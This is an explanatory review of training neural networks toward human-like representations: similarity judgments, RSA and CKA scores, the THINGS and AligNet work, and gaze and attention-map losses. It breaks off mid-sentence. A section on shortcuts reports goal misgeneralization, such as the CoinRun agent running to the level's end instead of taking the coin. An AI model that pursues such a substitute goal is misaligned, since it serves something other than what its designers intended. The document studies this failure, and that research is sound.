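# Regularizing neural networks toward human-like representations

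## What it means to make a network's representations human-like

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Ordinary training scores only the answers. Researchers who regularize a network toward human-like representations also score how it organizes its inputs internally, and penalize differences from how people organize them. The data on people can be judgments about which pictures look alike, records of where people look, explanations they write for their answers, or recordings of their brain activity. Much of the early work came from psychologists and neuroscientists who wanted better models of the mind. AI safety researchers are also interested because a network that sorts the world as people do might be more likely to learn the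 goal its designers intended.

### Representations and similarity matrices

When a network processes a picture, each of its internal units has some level of activity. The list of those levels is the network's representation of the picture, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The last hidden layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 4,096 units, so it represents every picture as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The closer two pictures' points are, the more similar their representations are in that layer.

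Psychologists infer the layout of a person's representations by asking how alike things are, because they can't read a person's representation of a cow directly from a list of numbers like this one. For example, four pictures (a cow in a meadow, a cow on a beach, an empty meadow and an empty beach) make six pairs, and a table with a similarity for every pair is called a similarity matrix. The invented figures below run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They show a person who judges similarity mainly by the animal and a network whose similarities depend mainly on the background.

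| Pair | Person | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cow in meadow, cow on beach | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Empty meadow, empty beach | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cow in meadow, empty meadow | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cow on beach, empty beach | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cow on beach, empty meadow | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cow in meadow, empty beach | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, compared network representations with human similarity ratings. They paid people online to rate the similarity of pairs of pictures from 0 to 10, using six sets of 120 pictures (animals, fruits, furniture and so on), and collected 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. They computed the networks' similarities as S = FFᵀ, where each row of F is the representation of one picture, so each entry of S is the inner product of two representations.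 Networks trained only to name objects predicted the human ratings fairly well but missed the groupings that people make. Peterson and colleagues then gave each network feature its own weight, fitted to the human ratings, which nearly doubled the variance explained. However, weights fitted to fruits did badly on animals, so the correction was specific to one category.

### The added loss

Reweighting leaves the network itself untouched. To change the network, one puts the human data into training. A loss is the number that training pushes down, and the general recipe adds a second one:

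total loss = task loss + λ × alignment loss

The task loss measures wrong answers, and the alignment loss measures distance from the human signal, for instance as the average squared difference between the two columns of the table above. The weight λ sets how much task performance the designer will give up for a closer match.

McClure and Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, built an early version of this, using a second network in place of a human. Their "student" network learned to sort pictures into 100 classes while an extra term pulled its pairwise distances toward those of a "teacher" network, which had learned a simpler ten-class task. To reduce computation, they compared only 2.5% of the pairs in each batch, and they steadily lowered the weight on the extra term to zero by the end of training. The student's error fell from 30.68% to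 28.77%. A rival method with no teacher, which trained the hidden layers on the class labels too, reached 29.46%, nearly two thirds of the same gain, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). McClure and Kriegeskorte planned to use brain recordings as the teacher next.

The added term is called a regularizer because, in machine learning, a regularizer selects among solutions that fit the training data equally well, and there are usually many. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network could solve this task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned position,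 and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

The four pictures show how an alignment loss would break such a tie. Suppose the task is to detect cows, and the labelled examples contain only cows in meadows and empty beaches. The rules "has a cow" and "is green" both get a task loss of zero. The alignment loss, averaged over the six pairs, is about 0.11 for the network in the table and zero for a network that matches the person, so the second network has a lower total loss for any positive λ. If people had judged only the last pair, the cow in the meadow and the empty beach, both networks would agree with the person and the alignment loss would not distinguish between them. The human data therefore has to include cases where the competing rules give different answers.

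Calling an alignment loss a regularizer stretches the term slightly. A textbook regularizer, such as a penalty on large weights, favors simple solutions in general, whereas an alignment loss also adds new information about particular inputs.

### How researchers score human-likeness

A network's units do not correspond one to one with neurons or anything else in a person, so the two cannot be compared unit by unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the standard solution, known as RSA, which builds a similarity matrix for each system from the same inputs and correlates the entries. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin and São Paulo, which can have similar layouts despite their very different sizes. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational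 Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating ranks because there is seldom reason to expect a linear relationship between the two sets of numbers. The network in the table above has a respectable rank correlation of 0.54 even though it sorts by background, which suggests that these scores need careful handling, especially when networks are trained to improve them.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarity structures, in a form that can serve directly as a loss. Let X and Y hold the two systems' activity, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

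CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain, it stays the same if one rotates a representation or scales it up uniformly, but it changes if one stretches some directions more than others.

Linear predictivity instead measures how well a weighted sum of the network's features reproduces each measured brain response. The score is R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², the share of variance explained, where X is now the brain responses, Y the network's activity and B the best-fitting weights. It is preferably computed on inputs not used in the fit. The score also depends on which system is used to predict the other. According to *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks*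 (2026), recent work found that models predict neural responses much better than neural responses predict models. A network can therefore capture most of a brain region's activity and also represent a great deal that the region does not.

Measuring odd-one-out accuracy requires only behavioural data from people. They see three pictures and choose the one that fits least. The network's choice is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations, and the score is the share of triplets on which network and person agree. A softened version can be used for training. It gives each pair {a, b} the probability exp(S_ab) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all three pairs, where S_ab is the similarity between the representations of a and b.

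People disagree with each other, so no model can score perfectly on any of these measures. The noise ceiling estimates the best attainable score. For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper bound by correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, and a lower bound by leaving that person out of the average. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports a ceiling of 67.22% for a large set of odd-one-out choices about everyday objects, where guessing gets 33%. A model that scores 60% on these choices is therefore only about 7 percentage points below the ceiling.

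Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that better image classifiers are not necessarily more human-like. Across the models they tested, classification accuracy had almost no correlation with odd-one-out accuracy (r = 0.099). Odd-one-out accuracy depended on the training data and objective, and hardly at all on model size or architecture. This leaves room for an alignment loss to help, and it does raise the scores. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine vision models with versions that had further training toward human similarity judgments. Average accuracy on triplets rose from 0.480 to 0.579. The correlation with activity in inferior temporal cortex, a brain region central to recognizing objects, rose from 0.352 to 0.404. The second result is more interesting because the further training used behavioural data but also improved predictions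 of brain activity.

### Shortcuts and unintended goals

The position rule for stars and moons is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the conditions that matter. Geirhos and colleagues describe real cases, including classifiers that fail to recognize cows away from grass and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in making its predictions.

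Something similar can happen to an agent's goal in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. They think this could be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states.

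Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. They trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

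This is hard to see from the raw scores. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way, and the small gap could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely removes the failure. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement after randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere. This remedy takes little effort, so an alignment loss has to be judged against it, but somebody must know in advance which feature to vary.

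When training doesn't settle which solution a model should learn, the outcome depends mostly on what Langosco and colleagues call inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. When the agent later faced a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, showing a bias toward colour.

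### The hope and the doubt

Making a network's representations more human-like would change its inductive bias, and the hope is that training would then settle less often on an unintended feature or goal. Designers choose their goals in human terms, so it should help if "coin" is as natural a unit for the network as it is for them, and "cow" is more natural than "cow plus grass". Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, call shared representation a precursor to common values and to generalization that people can follow. They give the example of a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist watching the same reaction, who would struggle to agree on what it showed or even on what they wanted from it. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make the same point about instructions, which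 a system without human concepts may misread in unfamiliar situations. Human-like representations might also help with ontology identification, the problem of finding what in a model's internal representations corresponds to the things people's goals refer to.

Some evidence supports the part about features. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found that the more human-aligned ones performed better on deliberately hard photographs and on changes of style such as sketches, even after correcting for ordinary accuracy. The most and least aligned models both learned better from a few examples than those in the middle, so human-likeness is at best one way to get this benefit. These are correlations among existing models, and they concern recognition, not goals.

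A network could represent the coin and the end wall as distinctly as a person does and still pursue the wall. The similarity matrix does not determine which of two well-separated things the network will pursue. In their survey of the field, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) accept that aligned representations do not guarantee aligned behaviour, though they expect the two to constrain each other.

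People take shortcuts too. Mineault and colleagues, who favour copying selected features of the brain, warn that naive copying would reproduce human bias and tribalism along with human strengths. Geirhos and colleagues note that the human rule is not always the one we want; in medicine, the aim may be to do better than people. On the pessimistic view, an alignment loss leaves a network about as likely to go wrong as before and only makes its errors look more familiar. Mineault and colleagues count familiarity as an advantage because people have experience dealing with human-like intelligence, but it could just as well make errors harder to notice.

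### The order of work

Testing the hope takes five steps, and most published work stops well before the last. The first is to choose a human signal that covers the relevant distinctions, as the cow example requires. The second is to train the network, which involves choosing a loss, a layer and λ.

The third step is to find out what caused any gain. Extra training pressure on the hidden layers can help whatever its source, as McClure and Kriegeskorte's competing method without a teacher shows. The natural check is a control condition, a training run that is identical except that the human signal is shuffled or replaced with random or non-human data.

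Side effects are the fourth issue. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), for example, used odd-one-out choices to train models that handle both pictures and text, and found a slight loss in performance on general tasks. This issue also includes inherited biases and whether the change survives later training.

The last step is to judge the learned objective by comparing agents trained with and without the human signal on a test like the relocated coin, where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions. A higher CKA or odd-one-out score cannot show which objective an agent has learned.

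## Training on human similarity judgments

An alignment loss compares a network's similarities with people's, so the most direct human signal is people's judgments of how alike things are. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of an error that training on such judgments should correct. Given pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

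### Collecting the judgments

The simplest way to collect similarity judgments is to ask people to rate how similar two items are. Peterson and colleagues collected ten ratings per pair on a scale from 0 to 10, paying raters two cents for every four pairs. This gets expensive as the set grows, since 120 pictures make 7,140 pairs and 1,854 pictures make 1.7 million. People may also mean different things by the same rating.

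In a multi-arrangement task, participants move pictures around a screen until similar things lie close together. Each arrangement gives a distance for every pair on the screen, and researchers average these distances over participants to get a similarity matrix.

An odd-one-out task doesn't require people to rate similarity on a scale. If someone shown a fox, a cat and a starfish chooses the starfish, they judge the fox and the cat to be the most similar pair, but the answer doesn't show how much more similar they are. Losing this information matters. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared several alignment scores, the one that used the size of people's ratings predicted model performance better than those that used only their order.

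Most of the training work uses THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, each picking the odd one out among three pictures. It covers 1,854 everyday objects, with one picture of each. That makes about 1.06 billion possible triplets, of which people have judged roughly one in 225. The researchers drew the triplets at random, so they usually mix unrelated things, such as a dog, a lamp and a banana. The answers therefore depend mostly on broad categories like "animal" or "food", and hardly at all on what distinguishes one breed of dog from another. This lack of fine detail explains much of what went wrong in early attempts to train on such data.

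### From one triplet to a loss

Suppose a network's similarities are 3 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the fox and the starfish, and 1 for the cat and the starfish. The softened odd-one-out rule, called the softmax, divides the exponential of each similarity (20.1, 2.7 and 2.7) by their total, 25.5. The network thus gives probability 0.79 to the fox and the cat being the closest pair, and 0.11 to each other pair.

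Now suppose that 60% of people choose the fox and the cat as the closest pair and 20% choose each of the other two. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p × ln(p/q) over the three pairs, where p is the human share and q the network's probability:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.79) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.11) ≈ 0.09

The loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. It is above zero because the network gives the fox–cat pair a higher probability than human judgments do. Training would reduce that pair's lead from 2 to about 1.1, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the loss is zero.

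A loss can also use one person's choice as a hard label. If that person chose the starfish as the odd one out, the loss would be −ln 0.79, or about 0.24. Training would then increase the fox–cat lead without limit, because the loss approaches zero only as the probability approaches 1. With many answers to the same triplet, the hard labels average out to the share of people who chose each item. THINGS has too few answers per triplet for that, so training a network to be unsure where people are unsure requires another way to estimate the shares.

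### Why naive alignment did damage

With the feature weights w that Peterson and colleagues fitted, the similarity of pictures i and j is

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

where f_ik is the value of feature k for picture i. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary linear regression, with a penalty on large weights because there were up to 4,096 of them. As a check for overfitting, they shuffled the regression's inputs and fitted the weights again, and the variance explained never reached 1%. They also compared AlexNet's layers. The match with people improved with depth up to the last hidden layer and then got worse at the classification output, which is one reason later work mostly aligns a layer near the end.

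In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) replaced the separate weights with a full matrix W, which can mix features as well as stretch them. They fitted W to the THINGS choices using the hard-label loss. What they call the naive version added only a penalty on large entries in W to this loss.

The naive transformation matched human judgments much better but did much worse on almost every task that depends on fine detail. Muttenthaler and colleagues took 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and found each one's nearest neighbour in the representations of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. After the transformation, only 12.2% of the photographs still had the same nearest neighbour. The THINGS choices rarely depend on what separates a terrier from a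 spaniel, so W could shrink the directions that encode this difference without increasing the loss.

Their remedy, the global-local transform, adds two terms that hold the representation in place:

loss = (1 − α) × global loss + α × local loss + λ‖W − cI‖²

The global loss is the triplet loss on human choices. For the local loss, each ImageNet picture gets a probability distribution over all the others, with more similar pictures given higher probability, and the loss penalizes changes in this distribution. The last term pulls W toward a uniform rescaling (I is the identity matrix and c is the average of W's diagonal entries), which would not change relative similarities. With this loss, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. Without the local loss, 73.7% did, so the last term accounts for most of this effect.

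The results for a large CLIP model show that the alignment score is a poor guide to the damage. Five-example classification means learning new categories from five labelled pictures each, and anomaly detection means spotting pictures that don't belong to a known category.

| | Original | Naive | Global-local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Five-example classification, average | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
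| Anomaly detection, average | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The two transforms are equally human-like by the odd-one-out alignment score, but their classification accuracy differs by 22 percentage points. The alignment score alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the transform to deliberately wrong answers, choosing an object in each triplet that people had not chosen. This either left the representation unchanged or made later performance substantially worse, so fitting arbitrary triplet answers does not produce the benefit.

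The transform barely helped networks trained only on ImageNet labels, except on tests that group pictures into broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that a linear map works only if the network already represents the concepts people use to organize objects. Such a map can make an existing direction for "animal" more prominent, but it can't add that concept to a network that doesn't represent it.

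### AligNet

Getting past that limit requires changing the network itself, but THINGS has too few pictures for this. Lampinen and Greff explain that a large model trained directly on them soon overfits and loses much of what it had learned. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead train a model to imitate human similarity judgments and use it to label far more pictures. They call the resulting dataset AligNet.

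The teacher model, which stands in for human judges, is SigLIP-So400m, a strong model trained on captioned images. Its weights stay frozen, and a fitted affine map x′ = Wx + b (a linear map plus a constant shift b) makes each representation x, a list of 1,152 numbers, more human-like. As in the global-local transform, a penalty keeps W close to a uniform rescaling.

Muttenthaler and colleagues use a new target that contains human uncertainty. They first fit a separate statistical model, VICE, to the THINGS choices. VICE gives each object a mean and a variance for its position on each of several dimensions. They draw 50 sets of positions from these distributions and average the predictions to get three probabilities for every triplet, including those that only one person judged. They then fit the map with the soft loss from the worked example, a step called uncertainty distillation. The teacher's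 accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the teacher on the roughly 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet's training set and used a standard algorithm to sort its representations into 500 clusters. They then made ten million new triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They labeled each triplet with the teacher's three probabilities instead of human judgments.

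Choosing triplets at random gave consistently and substantially worse results in later classification tests than choosing them using the clusters. Using ImageNet's labels instead of the clusters made virtually no difference.

**The students.** The last step trains other networks on the new labels, with all their weights free to change:

student loss = KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

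Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the triplets in a batch, θ is the student's current weights, and θ* is its weights before this training. The second term penalizes distance from θ* so that the student keeps most of what it had learned. The student's similarities are divided by 100 before the softmax, a value chosen by trial and error.

The teacher does seem necessary. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two students directly on THINGS, trying many settings, the students almost always became worse at classifying ImageNet pictures from one example per class. Despite training on THINGS, they also scored lower on it than the AligNet students.

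### Levels, and what the human data added

Since THINGS mostly tests broad categories, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a second set of judgments, called Levels, to test the students. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473 after dropping those who failed attention checks or ran out of time too often. Each person judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.

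The students improved most on coarse triplets, but not necessarily because of the human data. The teacher is a better model than some of its students, so imitating it might help even if it had never been fitted to human choices. As a control, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) repeat the whole procedure with a teacher that was not fitted to THINGS, in the supplement to the preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The table gives accuracy on coarse triplets. The three ViT models are image classifiers of increasing size, the DINO models learned from pictures without labels, CapPa learned to write captions, and SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions. "Linear map only" means fitting a map like the teacher's to the student without changing the student's weights.

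| Student | Original | Control: unfitted teacher | Linear map only | AligNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 40.1% | 58.8% | 46.3% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 57.8% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

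For ViT-B, the control, which imitates the unfitted teacher, accounts for 20 of the 32 points gained, so nearly two thirds of the improvement has nothing to do with human judgments. DINOv2 loses 8 points when it imitates the unfitted teacher but gains 11 when it imitates the fitted one. Averaged over the seven students, accuracy is 44.5% at the start, 54.7% with the control and 67.5% with human data, so a little over half of the gain depends on the human data. This is strong evidence that the human data has an effect, but papers that report only the first and last of these figures don't separate that effect from the effect of imitating a teacher.

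The "linear map only" column supports the conjecture from 2023. CapPa and SigLIP, which learned from text as well as images, get essentially all the benefit from a linear map. The ViT classifiers gain only a few points from it and need their weights changed to get the rest.

The human data matters less on fine-grained triplets. The seven students average 51.6% at the start, 57.6% with the control and 60.7% with AligNet. Any gain here is a little surprising, since THINGS contains so little information about differences within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the coarse structure from the human data and the teacher's own fine structure complement each other.

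Muttenthaler and colleagues also selected 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, for which the AligNet and control versions of ViT-B gave the most different similarities. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in content. The ratings correlated with AligNet's similarities at 0.64 and with the control's at −0.12. In the published examples, the control appears to separate pictures of the same kind of thing by colour or style. However, the researchers told the raters to ignore superficial visual features, which favours a model that also ignores them.

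### Scoring above human agreement

Every AligNet student scored above the human-to-human figure of 61.9% on coarse triplets. The students also scored higher than people on class-boundary triplets, reaching 93.1% to 94.2% compared with 89.2%. These results do not mean that the models understand human similarity better than humans do.

The model's score is how often it matches the majority answer of the five people who judged a triplet. The human score is how often one of those people matches the majority of the other four. Suppose 60% of the population would give one answer to a triplet and 20% would give each of the other two, with ties broken at random. A model that always gives the most popular answer will match the majority of five about 77% of the time. A single person will match the majority of the other four only about 49% of the time, because both the person and the small group often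 differ from the most popular answer. A model can therefore beat the human score by predicting the typical answer, without reproducing how individuals differ.

THINGS scores models against individual choices, and there none of the students passed the ceiling. The best of them, SigLIP, reached 62.5%.

The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured human uncertainty by response time and model uncertainty by the spread of the model's three probabilities. On coarse triplets, the correlation between these measures was −0.01 to 0.18 for the original models and about 0.5 after AligNet training. The control raised the correlation less, and lowered it for DINOv2.

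### Effects on recognition

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether AligNet's new representations help with ordinary recognition, because better agreement with people alone would be of limited interest outside psychology. They froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on top.

With one labelled example per category, AligNet training raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was DINOv2's on a dataset of pet breeds, where its accuracy rose to 2.7 times the original level. In the BREEDS tests, a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognize others. AligNet training helped every kind of model on these tests. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because models get them wrong, though ViT-B still classified only 15.2% of them correctly.

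Results were mixed on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures and on renditions such as sketches and sculptures. The average across models rose by 1.8 points on the corrupted pictures and 1.4 on the renditions, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. For SigLIP2, a stronger successor, the training had a negligible or even harmful effect across these altered versions of ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues think the training gives models clearer concepts, which doesn't help when the problem is a noisy image.

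In the supplement's results for the one-example tests, students of the teacher fitted to human judgments beat students of the unfitted teacher in 80 of 110 combinations (p < 0.01). The difference between these two groups was much smaller than the difference between either group and the original models. Most of the gain on these tests therefore comes from imitating a good teacher on well-chosen triplets, and the human judgments add a small, fairly consistent improvement.

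The evidence for BREEDS is indirect. The teacher model improved after training on the dataset it had labelled, and some students outperformed it on one of the four tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a hint that the human part of the data matters more for BREEDS. But the clusters could also explain the results, because training on them teaches a model to group the items in each cluster together, regardless of how the teacher was fitted.

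A network can match human similarity judgments well without being good at classifying images. One trained on AligNet from random weights did almost as well on THINGS as the pretrained students, but with one example per category it classified only about 27% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

Muttenthaler and colleagues name several limits of their work. The models do not account for context, individuals and cultures differ, and human judgments contain flaws that a technical system may do better without.

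### The U-shaped relation

If human-like structure helps recognition, one might expect every step toward it to help a little. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that the first steps can hurt. Their argument imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student using only comparisons, such as "it is closer to the sheep than to the cake". The student interprets each comparison in its own representation, where a fraction ε of them come out the wrong way round. This is a noisy channel, and information theory gives the amount that gets through per comparison:

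C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/C. If a tenth of them are reversed, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as a perfectly aligned student, and if three tenths are, about 8.4 times as many. When half are reversed (ε = 0.5), the comparisons carry no information. Above that point learning gets easier again, because a student who knows that most comparisons are reversed can flip them. Performance is therefore a U-shaped function of alignment.

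Sucholutsky and Griffiths's comparison of existing vision models roughly fits this. On ImageNet-A, the five most aligned models (by the score that uses the sizes of the ratings) averaged 59.9%, the five closest to the mean alignment averaged 10.3%, and the five least aligned averaged 30.9%. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variance in learning from one example. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure alignment.

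The match between theory and data is looser than it first appears. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, but the statistical test measured distance from the average model, which need not be at 50%. Models from the same family also cluster together. All the BEiT models, for instance, have very low alignment and learn well from few examples, so the left arm of the U may partly reflect other properties of BEiT.

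Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that when high alignment is out of reach, it may be better not to try to align a model at all. The training experiments suggest that the level of alignment matters far less than what training does to the rest of the representation. Naive and global-local CLIP had the same odd-one-out accuracy but very different classification accuracy, so odd-one-out accuracy alone can't explain the difference.

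### Context and language

All these methods assume that two pictures have one fixed similarity, but people's judgments shift with what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) illustrates this with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When people also saw a picture of a deer as context, they picked the canoe, since the cart picture has an animal in it.

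Born and colleagues let the context picture c change the similarity:

s_ij|c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

A small network uses the context picture to compute the matrix A_c, which gives some directions in the representation more weight than others. This raised odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over the same model without context, and it improved both AligNet-trained and ordinary models. Part of the apparent mismatch between networks and people therefore comes from not modeling the context in which people made their judgments.

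People saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues treat the two chosen pictures as the closest pair and an unchosen picture as the odd one out, although nobody compared the chosen pictures with each other, as a true odd-one-out task would require.

Work on language models has so far measured similarity structure more than trained it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old, make odd-one-out choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects. The choices yielded 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and the resulting similarities aligned strongly with people's. On the coarse triplets in Levels, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%, which is about the rate at which people agree with each other and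 lower than the score of every AligNet student.

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that language models may have the same weakness as vision models. Predicting the next word mostly requires telling likely words apart, and does little to shape how the model arranges concepts that rarely compete for the same place in a sentence. The odd-one-out training in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* is a step toward testing this, but researchers would need a text version of AligNet's control to tell whether human judgments add anything to what a good teacher model already provides.

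## Training on human attention maps and gaze in vision and robotics

Similarity judgments show which pictures people find alike, but not which parts of the pictures they relied on. A map of the regions a person marks as important shows this directly. If someone marks the cow and not the grass in a picture of a cow in a meadow, that one picture is enough to distinguish the rule "has a cow" from the rule "is green". Researchers have trained image classifiers, models that read X-rays, and robots on such maps and on recordings of where people look.

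### Looking, marking and relying

An eye tracker records where a person looks as a series of fixations, the short pauses between eye movements. A fixation doesn't always land on something important. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the person may be ruling out a distractor or rechecking something already seen. Experts also differ in where they look. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports that the gaze paths of five radiologists reading the same 41 chest X-rays correlated at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

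The regions people mark as important for recognizing a picture differ from those that attract attention when people view pictures without a task. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) compared the two by flashing partly hidden pictures at 120 people, who had 550 milliseconds to say whether there was an animal. Accuracy peaked once 6% of the pixels were visible in the group shown regions that other people had marked as important, but not until the whole picture was visible in the group shown regions that attract attention.

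Neither kind of map shows what a network's output depends on. This can be tested directly by covering part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. An approximation that takes less computation is the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each pixel or region. A map of these values is called a saliency map. Many networks also have attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to the next stage of processing, but these can be a poor guide to what the network uses. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues covered regions of pictures and measured the effect on a network's answers. The effect had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

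### Where to attach the loss

An alignment loss can compare the human map with either the network's attention weights or its gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues tried both on visual question answering, where a network answers questions about pictures. Such networks often guess from the question alone, for instance answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The VQA-CP test exposes this guessing because its most common answers differ from those in the training data.

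HINT, a method from Selvaraju and colleagues, ranks the regions of a picture by human attention and again by the gradient of the correct answer's score. For each pair of regions that the two rankings order differently, the loss adds the gap between the network's importance values for those regions. With human maps for about 6% of the training data, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights instead left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers need not use the regions the attention weights select, whereas the gradient depends on every layer. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the human maps contributed to HINT's gain.

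Saliency maps can mislead too. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained classifiers so that their class activation maps, which show how much each region adds to the score for a class, highlighted the edges of the image. Most of the classifiers learned to do this without performing any worse. A network can therefore satisfy a loss on its map without relying on the regions the map highlights.

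### ClickMe and the neural harmonizer

Linsley and colleagues collected their importance maps in 2017 with an online game called ClickMe. A player saw a picture with its category and painted over the parts most useful for recognizing the object. A neural network classified the object from the painted parts alone. The player scored more points the sooner the network's answer was correct, and the round ended after seven seconds. The 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. They mostly painted the faces of animals and parts such as the wheels of vehicles. Two players' maps of the same picture correlated at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.18 for maps of different pictures.

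The 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their rounds than in the first, which suggests that players did not learn to mark what the network responded to instead of what they themselves found useful.

Linsley and colleagues added attention modules to a standard classifier, ResNet-50, and trained it with

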